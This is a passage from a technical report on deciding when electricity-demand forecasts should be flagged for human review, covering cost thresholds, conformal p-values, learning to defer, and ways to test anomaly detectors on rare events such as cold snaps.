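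In forecast review, declining means passing the case to a person, who may or may not fix it. Let p be the chance that the forecast is bad, L the loss a bad forecast would cause, r the chance that a review repairs it and c the cost of the review. Releasing the forecast has an expected cost of pL. Reviewing it costs c + p(1 − r)L, because some bad forecasts get through anyway. The company should therefore flag the forecast when

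p · L · r > c.

Suppose a bad forecast costs €500, a review costs €20, and reviewers repair half of the bad forecasts they see. A review then saves more than it costs, on average, when the chance that the forecast is bad is above 20 / (500 × 0.5), or 8%. The repair rate of one half is an assumption, and each company has to measure its own.

The threshold should change with the stakes. If spare power is scarce one evening and a bad forecast would cost €2,000, the threshold falls to 2%. *Removable Defects* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from Chow's rule and calls a system badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold as the stakes rise.

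The formula assumes that reviewers never make a good forecast worse. If they spoil 1% of the good forecasts they see, and each spoiled forecast costs €500, the threshold rises from 8% to 9.8%.

A detector's score is not usually a probability, so the company has to convert it to one using past cases. If 160 out of 2,000 past forecasts with scores close to 0.90 were bad, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of 8%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which never happens in practice. But the company does not need every probability to be exact, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. If the threshold is between 6% and 10%, confusing those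 two probabilities would change the decision, but confusing 30% with 60% would not.

For forecasts of quantities, Chow's rule becomes a limit on variance. Cheng and colleagues show that, under squared-error loss, the best policy is to decline whenever the variance of the true value, given the input, exceeds the penalty for declining. This rule would flag the steelworks district every day unless it also took the repair rate into account. If reviewers can repair only 2% of the bad forecasts there, a review saves at most €10, which is less than the review costs, even when the forecast is certain to be bad.

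### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 district forecasts are bad on a given day. The detector catches 80% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 8 bad forecasts and about 50 good ones, so only about 14% of its roughly 58 flags are right. At ten minutes each, the reviews take more than nine hours. If they had to be finished within an hour, the company would need ten reviewers.

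Even so, the detector saves more than it costs under the cost assumptions above. The table shows the results for the same detector when fewer forecasts are bad.

| Bad forecasts per 1,000 | Bad forecasts flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Saved by repairs | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% | €2,000 | €1,150 |
| 5 | 4 | 49.8 | 7% | €1,000 | €1,075 |
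| 2 | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% | €400 | €1,030 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but it isn't worth using when fewer than about 5.4 forecasts in 1,000 are bad. A company that improves its forecaster may therefore need to raise its threshold.

A detector can also save money overall while flagging too many forecasts. Suppose the company lowers the threshold and gets 50 more flags, only one of which is right. The extra reviews cost €1,000 and save €250. The detector still gains €100 overall, so the company might not notice the mistake. At the best threshold, the last flags added are right just often enough to cover the cost of reviewing them, which here means 4 in 50. This corresponds to a 1970 result by Chow, restated in *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), that the slope of a graph of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold.

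### Conformal p-values

Bad forecasts may be too scarce for the company to estimate p at each score. It can still limit false alarms, because that requires only ordinary past cases. A conformal p-value compares the score of a new case with the scores of a calibration set, which consists of past cases kept out of training. With n calibration cases, scores S₁ to Sₙ and a new score s,

p-value = (1 + number of Sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1).

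For example, if 19 of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new case, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Unlike p in the cost formula, the p-value is not the chance that the forecast is bad.

If the company flags every case with a p-value of at most α, it will flag an ordinary new case with a probability of at most α. This is because the score of a new case of the same kind as the 999 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 2% chance of being among the top 20, for example. This reasoning requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information.

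The guarantee holds for any detector, even one that assigns scores at random, but it does not limit the rate of misses. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) notes that a weak detector can produce valid p-values and still find very little. A random detector with α at 2% would miss 98% of the bad forecasts.

The calibration set also determines what α limits. If the set includes all past cases, α limits the share of all forecasts flagged on days similar to those in the set. If it includes only past cases with good forecasts, α limits the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good forecasts that are flagged. Neither limit applies to a good forecast made in new conditions, such as GraphCast's forecast of the Dubai rain.

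The limit is also only an average over many possible calibration sets, and a company has just one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the actual false-alarm rate varies between sets. For continuous scores and independent cases, the rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 calibration cases and α at 2%, the standard deviation is about 0.44 percentage points, so a company could have an actual rate of 2.9%, or 29 false alarms a day instead of 20.

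Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version that holds for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration cases, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so it flags fewer cases and misses more unusual ones. Even this version requires the cases to be independent. A thousand districts on the same cold morning share one weather system, so the company learns much less from them than it would from a thousand separate mornings.

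### Seasons and trends

Exchangeability fails when conditions change with time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a calibration set from a long mild period, followed by a sudden spike in heat. The hot day is not interchangeable with the mild ones, so the ranking argument no longer works. Seasons and steady growth in demand also break the assumption, and they can distort novelty scores too.

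One remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. With a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each case,

p-value = (1 + sum of wᵢ over cases with Sᵢ ≥ s) / (1 + sum of all wᵢ).

Suppose that 249 of the 999 calibration cases come from winter, including 15 of the 19 with high scores. For a January forecast, the company gives winter cases a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The p-value rises from 0.02 to 16/250, or 0.064, so the company no longer flags the case at the 2% level.

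Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply a known bound on how far the false-alarm rate can drift:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + (sum of wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ).

Here dᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if past case i and the new case swapped places. If the second term is 0.03 and the nominal rate is 2%, the actual rate could be as high as 5%. A company rarely knows dᵢ, so the bound mainly shows why past cases similar to the new one should get more weight.

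Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights from past prediction errors. On a signal with a repeating cycle, their method gave more weight to errors from similar parts of the cycle. Their scores require the true value, so the method detects problems only after the event. However, a company could use the same weighting with scores that are available beforehand.

To handle a slow trend, the company can give older cases less weight. But if each case has 99% of the weight of the next newer one, the weights add up to at most about 100. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.01, so the detector can never flag an input at the 0.5% level.

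Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that weighting corrects for a change in how often different inputs occur, but only if all of them appear in the calibration set. It does not correct for concept shift, such as the one during the French lockdown.

The company can also monitor whether its calibration set has gone out of date. One method that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√(p-value) for each new case. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the score unchanged, while four p-values of 0.02 in a row raise it from 1 to 156. If nothing has changed, an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off. This again assumes that each new p-value is valid given the earlier ones, and a week-long cold spell could set off the alarm without any lasting change.

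### Checking 1,000 districts at once

With α at 2%, a company that checks 1,000 districts a day can expect up to 20 false alarms a day even if every forecast is good. Lowering α reduces false alarms but increases misses. The company can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe this rate as the share of investigation effort that is wasted.

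The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The company sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k · α / m.

It then flags the first k cases. With 1,000 districts and α at 20%, the limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.002. If six districts have a p-value of 0.001, four have 0.002 and no later p-value is within its limit, the company flags ten districts. On average, no more than a fifth of such flags should be false.

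This procedure needs a large calibration set. With 999 cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, but a district is flagged on its own only if its p-value is 0.0002 or lower. The detector would flag nothing unless at least five districts had extreme scores on the same day. To flag a single bad thermometer, the company would need at least 4,999 calibration cases.

Although all the p-values depend on the same calibration set, Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works if the ordinary new cases are independent of each other. Neighbouring districts under one cold front are not independent, so their scores rise together. The limit also applies only to the average over many days. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) stresses that the share of false flags on a particular occasion can be different. For example, the company might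 have many days with no false alarms and then one day with 200.

### Coverage and error

In selective regression, a company first decides how many forecasts it can reject, which sets the coverage, or the share of forecasts it keeps. It then chooses which forecasts to reject so that the average error of the rest, known as the risk, is as low as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares this approach with two others. One assigns a penalty to each rejection, and the other sets a target for reducing the risk and keeps as many cases as possible.

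Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) show in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* that a price and a rejection rate are two ways of setting the same threshold. To reject 3% of forecasts, the company estimates the variance for each case and rejects the 3% with the highest values. Chow's rule would reject the same cases if the price were set to the lowest variance among them. Once the company has a model of the variance, it can set the threshold from inputs alone, without true values, so it can use this morning's 1,000 districts.

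Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on real series, including 366 monthly tourism series, in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*. They trained a second model to predict how large the forecaster's next error would be compared with its other errors on the same series. Because errors are compared only within a series, one that is always hard to predict does not take up all the rejections. They compared this model with a ranking by the width of the forecast's uncertainty interval and with a perfect ranking by actual error.

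The table shows the average error of the kept forecasts, relative to the size of the values. The last column, calculated from the second, gives the average error of the forecasts added at each step, assuming the method rejected exactly the intended share.

| Share rejected | Ranked by predicted error | Ranked by interval width | Perfect ranking | Error of newly rejected forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
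| None | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.307 | – |
| 5% | 0.295 | 0.304 | 0.275 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.284 | 0.310 | 0.256 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.264 | 0.322 | 0.226 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.244 | 0.330 | 0.203 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.226 | 0.343 | 0.182 | 0.35 |

Rejecting 40% of the second model's forecasts reduced the error on the rest by about a quarter. But the forecasts rejected last had an average error of 0.35, not much above the overall average of 0.307, so reviewing them would achieve less than reviewing the first 5%. Ranking forecasts by interval width made the results worse after the first step, because wider intervals went with slightly smaller errors on these series.

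The rejected tourism months still need a forecast from another source, so the falling error in the second column does not mean that rejection improved the forecasts overall. Rejecting 40% of the months would lower the overall error only if the fallback's average error on those months were below about 0.43, the original model's average error on them.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule and selective regression flag cases based on the model's expected error. Learning to defer also uses the person's expected error, and flags a case only if the person is expected to do better than the model.

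Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, derive the best rule when people can handle at most a share b of cases. The system should send a case to a person when

expected model loss − expected human loss > t.

The threshold t is zero unless that would flag more forecasts than the limit b allows, in which case t is just high enough to stay within the limit. Suppose the model's expected squared error is 100 for the steelworks district and 16 for the hill town, and the reviewer's is 100 for the district and 4 for the town. A ranking by the model's error would put the steelworks district first. The rule of Okati and colleagues puts the hill town first, because the reviewer's expected error there is 12 lower than the model's. The steelworks forecast stays with the model even if the reviewer has time to spare, because the reviewer's expected error is the same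 as the model's.

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to three forecasting datasets. Its system consults an expert when the expert's expected squared error, plus a penalty for consulting, is lower than its own. On the Jena dataset, the system consulted an expert every time with no penalty, 60.6% of the time with a penalty of 0.8, and never with a penalty of 6.4. On the Delhi dataset, with a penalty of 0.22, it consulted an expert in only 8 of 472 rounds. The "experts" were simple statistical models, so the results show that the method responds to the penalty, but not that it can predict when a person will do better.

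Learning how well people forecast is harder because it requires records of their forecasts. A company that has only ever reviewed flagged cases does not know how its staff would have done on the others. Many methods for teams also require every expert's answer to every training case. The method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) requires only one expert's answer per case. In tests on financial fraud, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average, but the nine fraud analysts were simulated.

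The records should also come from people reviewing the model's forecasts, because someone who sees the model's number first may do better or worse than someone who forecasts from scratch. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to combine people and models, distinguishes systems in which a person checks the model's prediction from those in which either the person or the model makes it alone. Reviewing flagged forecasts belongs to the first group, and learning to defer belongs to the second.

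Researchers disagree about whether to train the forecaster and the deferral rule together. Okati and colleagues show that a model trained to handle every case is usually not the best one for a system that passes some cases to people, because it uses part of its capacity on those cases. Alves and colleagues object that a model not trained to handle those cases will do badly on them if people are unavailable. This objection is strong for electricity demand, since a cold snap can create more difficult cases than the staff can review.

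### A fixed threshold or a daily quota

A fixed threshold flags a different number of forecasts each day, while a fixed quota keeps the workload steady. Suppose the company can review 30 forecasts a day. On a quiet day, four forecasts are above the 8% threshold, and the next 26 each have a 1% chance of being bad. Reviewing those 26 to fill the quota costs €520 and saves an expected €65. When a cold front arrives, 200 districts each have a 20% chance of a bad forecast, and the quota leaves 170 of them unreviewed. Each of those reviews would have cost €20 and saved an expected €50, so the expected loss is €5,100.

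Combining the cost threshold with a limit on reviews works better than using either alone. The system flags cases above the threshold and, if there are more than reviewers can handle, keeps those with the highest p · L · r. This matches the result of Okati and colleagues, in which the limit on human work is a maximum that need not be reached. The limit has to be adjustable because staff have different schedules and days off, as Alves and colleagues point out. On the day of the cold front, a reviewer could also check the shared weather forecast once instead of opening 200 districts one by one.

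If flagged cases wait in a queue, the threshold should rise as the queue grows. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove this for language-model answers that go to experts for checking. In their model, the system sends an answer to an expert only if its expected error cost exceeds the cost of the review plus that of the extra delay to other cases. Suppose reviewers finish one case per period and each waiting case costs €1 per period. If no more cases arrive, adding a case to a queue of 10 adds €11 in waiting costs, which raises the company's threshold from 8% to 12.4%. With 40 cases waiting, the threshold rises to 24.4%. A publication deadline is stricter still, because a review that finishes after it has no benefit.

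Long queues can also make reviewers less reliable, although Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, criticise most earlier methods for ignoring how fatigue and other factors change experts' performance, and adjust deferral according to each expert's recent results. If the company's repair rate fell from one half to one quarter late in a shift, its threshold should double to 16%.

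Saketos and colleagues studied a system that learns the right answer only for cases it sends to experts. A forecasting company has an advantage because electricity meters eventually show the true demand in every district, flagged or not. But the company can't tell from meter readings whether a reviewer would have repaired an unflagged forecast, so it has to review some of those as well. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) warns that reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time to collect such data can waste that time when the workload fluctuates. The company could do these extra reviews mainly on quiet days, though the repair rates it measures then may not hold in a cold snap.

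## How can a detector be tested when the conditions it looks for are rare?

The company needs past bad forecasts to test whether its threshold works, but it has few from conditions like a record cold morning. It also has to define a correct flag, because the same detector can look perfect under one definition and poor under another.

### What counts as a correct flag

Some researchers count a flag as correct if the input was unlike the training data, and others if the forecast's error exceeded a stated limit, such as 5%. If a company makes 1,000 forecasts in a day and the detector flags exactly the 40 that have unusual inputs, all 40 flags are correct by the first definition, but only those on forecasts with errors above 5% are correct by the second.

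| | Bad forecast | Good forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (unusual input)** | 10 | 30 |
| **Not flagged (ordinary input)** | 10 | 950 |

The detector correctly classified every input as usual or unusual, but it missed half of the bad forecasts, and three-quarters of the forecasts it flagged were not bad.

Guérin and colleagues measured this gap with image classifiers. They simulated a perfect detector of unusual images by giving it the right answers, and ran it in 54 tests, pairing each of 27 sets of unusual images with each of two networks. In 18 of the tests, the unusual images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, so every prediction on them was wrong. Even then, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests, because those errors were on ordinary images. Six real detectors also ranked differently under the two definitions.

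"Unusual" is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues note that only the training cases are unambiguously familiar. When inputs have many variables, even ordinary new cases almost always lie outside the region that the training cases enclose.

The company should therefore judge flags by forecast error, except when it is looking for data faults, because a stuck thermometer is worth finding even when the forecast turns out to be right.

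The error in turn depends on which record is treated as the truth. The hill town's forecast of 62 MW was 6% below the metered peak of 66 MW. If the company later corrected a meter fault and lowered the peak to 65 MW, the error would be 4.6% and the correct flag would become a false alarm. Weather researchers face the same problem. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing the reference dataset reversed some of their rankings. The company should choose its error limit and its source of true values before the test, and repeat the test with a second source if one exists.

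### Why random splits leak information

The easiest test, training on a random four-fifths of past hours and scoring the detector on the rest, fails for time series. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) explains that neighbouring hours share the same weather, so near-copies of the test hours end up in the training data. If a cold snap lasts 120 hours, about 96 of them go into training, and 96% of the test hours have at least one adjacent hour in the training data.

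The forecaster then only has to fill gaps between known values, which *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes is a different problem from forecasting. The forecaster will probably do this well and leave too few bad forecasts to test the detector on.

How the data is split can make a large difference to test results. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a wind-speed study in which accuracy differed by 20.5% between a suitable and an unsuitable split. It also cites work on a ship's fuel use, recorded every second, which found that random splitting can change which model looks best.

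Information from the test cases can leak into the detector even when the split is sound. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns against preparing the data before setting the test cases aside. For example, if the company takes the minimum and maximum for a box detector from the whole series, no test day can fall outside the box.

*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* gives three alternatives:

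- **Chronological hold-out:** The company tests on the final period, ideally a full year so that every season is included.
- **Blocked cross-validation:** It keeps whole days or weeks together when it divides the data into groups.
- **Rolling origin:** It retrains at regular intervals on everything up to that date and tests on the period that follows, as it would in normal use.

Neighbouring blocks can still meet at their edges. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes a variant of blocked cross-validation that leaves a gap between training and test data to make them more independent. However the data are split, the company should tune its settings on earlier data and use the test period only once.

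### Withholding whole events, years or regions

A chronological split still lets the detector learn from earlier cold snaps. To test how it responds to something new, the company has to withhold every similar event from training, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. The company also has to remove those events from the calibration set, because their high scores would raise the threshold and the detector might fail to flag the next cold snap.

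The most direct test of a new condition is to remove past examples, such as cold snaps, from the training data and retrain the forecaster, but someone has to decide which events are similar enough to remove. The retrained forecaster is also not the one the company uses, and the errors and scores both change once the company puts the cold snaps back and trains its final model.

Withholding a year of data is simpler, but that year may contain one cold snap or none. It may also be further in time from some models' training data than from others'. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested on 2022, which was outside the training data of all their models, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021 and GenCast-mini only on data up to 2018. Withholding a region has a similar weakness, because the training data may include the same storm recorded in a neighbouring town.

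Many tests withhold some categories of a dataset and treat them as unusual. Lunardi and colleagues object that the withheld categories share the same sensors and recording conditions as the rest, so these tests understate how much real conditions differ. Detectors can perform much worse in harder tests. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018), the detectors of the time quickly approached random guessing as the images became more realistic.

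Success with one kind of event is also weak evidence that a detector will catch another, as Li and colleagues found when they tuned detectors to particular sets of images. A detector that catches withheld cold snaps may still miss heatwaves.

### Altering inputs and replaying past crises

The company can create as many unusual inputs as it needs by altering real ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* does this for a program that learns to land a simulated spacecraft, testing eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance. Several detectors easily found distorted sensor readings and sudden switches in conditions, but delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to its controls were difficult to detect. An average over all nine kinds would hide this difference.

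The benchmark adds sensor faults by editing stored records, but it introduces control faults while the simulation is running, because an engine fault changes the rest of the flight and an edited record would not show that. Scores can also drift during a normal flight, so the benchmark compares each disturbed flight with undisturbed ones at the same moment.

Altering inputs works well when the electricity company wants to test for data faults. It can replace a real January reading of 2°C with 15°C and rerun the forecaster. The real weather hasn't changed, so the company can compare the new forecast with metered demand and check whether the error exceeds the limit. If it instead lowers the temperature to −25°C to imitate a record cold morning, nobody knows what demand would have been. The test can then show whether the detector flags the cold, but not whether the forecast was bad.

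The company can test its detector by replaying a past crisis, for which the real outcomes are known. For example, it can run its current forecaster and detector on the days before the December 2022 storm, using a model trained only on earlier data. It has to use the weather forecasts issued at the time, because temperatures measured later would give the model information that nobody had then. Old forecasts are often missing. The available archive of WeatherNext 2 forecasts lacked some from December 2021, so Van Velthoven and colleagues had to leave the first ten days of January 2022 out of their test.

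Hindsight is hard to remove from a test that replays past events, because the designer already knows what happened. For example, a designer might add a list of government closures to the inputs after the 2020 lockdowns. The detector would then do well in a replay of March 2020, but this would not show that a detector built before the lockdowns could have caught them.

### Running the detector silently

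In a silent trial, the detector runs on live data, but the people making decisions do not see its flags. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a Toronto children's hospital, testing a model that uses ultrasound scans to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. The model flags kidneys likely to need surgery rather than doubtful forecasts, but the same kind of trial works for both.

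The team set the threshold to flag 90% of the kidneys in their validation data that needed surgery. The table shows results for the image-only version of the model. The catch rate is the share of kidneys needing surgery that the model flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other kidneys that it flagged.

| Test | AUROC | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
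| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent trial, after a correction | 0.84 | 99% | 74% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 48% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged all 523 kidneys. The patients were younger than in the training data, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.84.

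The false-alarm rate was still 74%, more than twice the rate in the original test. The model again ranked the kidneys fairly well, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it did not reflect this problem.

A silent trial is good at finding faults like these. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, such a trial can also measure accuracy, reliability and speed under normal conditions, but it cannot directly show whether a system would reduce anyone's workload. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that hospitals have no formal guidance for silent trials and that the way researchers report them varies widely.

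Silent trials are much less useful for testing how a detector handles rare events. If a severe cold snap comes once every five years on average, a six-month trial has only about a 10% chance of including one.

### Which measure answers the operator's question?

In forecast review, AUROC measures how often the detector gives a bad forecast a higher score than a good one. It averages over all thresholds, including many that no company would use.

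Suppose 10 of the 1,000 forecasts are bad and the company can review 30. Detector A scores eight of the bad forecasts above all the good ones and the other two in the middle of the good ones. Detector B scores all ten just below the highest-scoring 10% of good forecasts. Both have an AUROC of 0.90.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bad forecasts caught with 30 flags | 8 | 0 |
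| Precision with 30 flags | 27% | 0% |
| Bad forecasts among the 970 released | 2 | 10 |
| False-alarm rate when catching 9 of the 10 | 50% | 10% |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, so it shows how much of the reviewers' time goes to bad forecasts. With 30 reviews a day, detector A is clearly better. If the company had to catch at least nine of the ten bad forecasts, it would choose detector B and would have to review more than 100 forecasts. A false-alarm rate at a fixed catch rate is therefore useful only if the company needs that catch rate.

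Research papers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary cases pass instead, which would give the company about 50 false alarms a day.

A detector can have an AUROC close to 1 even when nearly all its flags are wrong. In the second silent trial, 279 of the scans came from infants with swelling in both kidneys, and only one of those scans showed a kidney that needed surgery. The final model's AUROC for this group was 0.98, because that scan scored higher than almost all the others. But at the chosen threshold, the model also flagged 42% of the other 278 scans, or about 117 false alarms for one correct flag, so its precision was below 1%. The area under the curve of precision against catch rate was 0.08, a much clearer sign of the problem.

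The curve of error against coverage shows how the average error of the released forecasts changes as the company flags more forecasts for review. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends this curve because each rejected prediction costs money to handle, and a ROC curve does not show that cost.

Researchers often summarise this curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area puts too much weight on bad forecasts that the detector ranks as very safe. Such a forecast is released at every threshold, and it makes up a large share of the released forecasts when the company releases only a few. Among 1,000 forecasts, a bad one ranked safest adds about 11 times as much to the area as a bad one ranked in the middle.

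Traub and colleagues divide the total error of the released forecasts by the number of all forecasts, released or not. An error in the forecast ranked safest then counts only twice as much as an error in one ranked in the middle. They compared 13 scoring methods on six datasets, and the new measure substantially changed how the methods ranked on five of them.

A company that has already decided how many forecasts it can review needs to know how many bad forecasts are caught with that many flags and how many are released, not the area under a curve. If it has instead set a limit on bad forecasts, a better measure is "coverage at target risk", which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses for identifying molecules. Here it would be the largest share of forecasts the company could release while keeping bad ones below, say, 0.5% of those released, at a stated level of confidence.

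### What 20 past events can show

Suppose the company finds 20 severe cold snaps in its records and the detector flags all of them. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the detector misses a share m of such events, and the events are independent, it will catch 20 in a row with probability (1 − m)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the detector misses fewer than about 14% of cold snaps. If it had missed one of the 20, the limit would be about 22%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the company would need the detector to catch 59 cold snaps without a miss, and to show that it is below 1%, 299. At two cold snaps a winter, 59 would take almost 30 years.

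Counting districts instead of events doesn't solve the problem, because districts under the same cold front are not independent.

Small samples also make it hard to choose between detectors. Suppose one detector catches 18 of the 20 events, and another catches 15 of those 18 and no others. They differ on only three events. If the two were equally good, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the same detector caught all three and the other missed them.

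The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the miss rate, because the company has thousands of good forecasts. A test report may therefore give a precise false-alarm rate but a very uncertain miss rate, and it should include the uncertainty range for both.

### When detection can be learned at all

More data would narrow these ranges, but only for the kinds of event in the test. Theorists have asked whether any method could learn to recognise unusual inputs in general from ordinary examples alone. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough ordinary examples, can get as close as desired to the best possible rule, whichever unusual inputs from a stated family appear later.

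*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs is impossible without restrictions on the data. One obstacle is that ordinary and unusual conditions can produce the same input. Suppose a flat demand curve occurs on some ordinary Sundays and also during lockdowns. Whether to flag it depends on how common lockdowns are, which can't be learned from ordinary data.

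Detection can be impossible even when ordinary and unusual inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many possibilities for what counts as ordinary. If past temperatures include 2°C and 4°C, even treating 3°C as ordinary relies on the assumption that nearby temperatures are alike.

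One sufficient assumption is a minimum gap τ between ordinary and unusual inputs. The detector can then use a simple rule:

flag x if its distance to the nearest training case is more than τ.

Anything within τ of an ordinary case must be ordinary, so this rule never misses an unusual input. Its false alarms become rarer as the training cases fill in the ordinary region. If that region has a known maximum size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough. They prove similar results when ordinary and unusual inputs do not overlap and the probability density of either group changes smoothly.

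The gap assumption holds for a thermometer that reports 60°C in the hill town, but not for a morning of −16°C after a previous record of −15°C, because the weather passes from ordinary to extreme without a gap. The positive result therefore applies better to gross faults than to the gradual extremes that forecasters worry about. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

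A detector that relies on a single score can also miss a change in conditions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that different sets of conditions can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. With the Mahalanobis distance from the hot-city example, a very hot day after very high demand scores 4.2, and so does a very cool day after very low demand. If all of these cool days were replaced by these hot ones, the distribution of scores would not change.

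These results concern unusual inputs, but the company wants to find bad forecasts, which is harder. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a limit that applies here. Two towns could have identical demand at every temperature down to −15°C. Below that, heat pumps in one town switch to a much less efficient mode and demand jumps, while the other town has no such change. The past data and tomorrow's temperature forecast of −20°C are the same for both towns, so any test based on them must raise an alarm equally often in both. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate in the harmless town would therefore catch the problem in the other only 5% of the time.

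The company can still flag both towns because −20°C is new. It cannot learn from the data which forecast will fail, so it needs outside knowledge, such as how the heat pumps work. It has neither test cases nor outside knowledge for conditions nobody has imagined. Good results on cold snaps, lockdowns and stuck thermometers are evidence of how the detector handles similar events, but the company can only assume that it would handle other events as well.

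### Testing again after a change

Retraining the forecaster can make earlier test results outdated. Guérin and colleagues define the ideal detector by the cases a particular model gets wrong, so a new model needs a different detector even for the same task. For example, if the company adds last winter's cold snap to the training data, similar mornings will get lower novelty scores, and the detector could stop flagging them even if the forecasts are still bad.

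*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that unusual inputs can trigger retraining of the model and the detector, and an update of the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe to use. The company should repeat its replays and fault tests with each new version and whenever a weather supplier or data format changes, because the kidney model failed because of a file format even though the model itself had not changed.

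A repeated test gradually loses its value as developers adjust the system to pass it. Kwong and colleagues used the first silent trial to find and correct their model's faults, then added the trial's data to the training set. They therefore collected 711 new scans for the second trial.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the company cannot reliably reset the threshold from recent scores without checking any true values. Suppose the detector used to flag 2% of ordinary inputs. Now 3% of all inputs are faulty, and their scores look just like those of the ordinary inputs it used to flag. The share of inputs it flags rises from 2% to 4.9%. A harmless change in ordinary conditions could produce exactly the same scores, so the company cannot tell from the scores alone which has happened.

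If the company assumes the change is harmless and raises the threshold until the detector flags 2% again, the detector will catch only about 40% of the faulty inputs. If the company assumes a fault and leaves the threshold alone, it may get more than twice as many false alarms as intended. Someone has to check some of the cases to find out which assumption is right.

### Choosing which cases to check

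Meters record actual demand, but other facts take work to establish. Someone may have to visit a thermometer to check whether it is faulty, and hospital staff may have to read records to learn what happened to patients.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, developed a method for choosing which cases people should check. They look for failure patterns, which are groups of similar cases that a model gets wrong. The user decides how similar the cases must be and how many make a pattern. In each round:

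1. The system estimates how likely each unchecked case is to belong to an undiscovered failure pattern, based on the results for similar cases.
2. It selects a batch that favours likely failures but also includes cases that differ from one another.
3. People check the batch, and the system updates its estimates.

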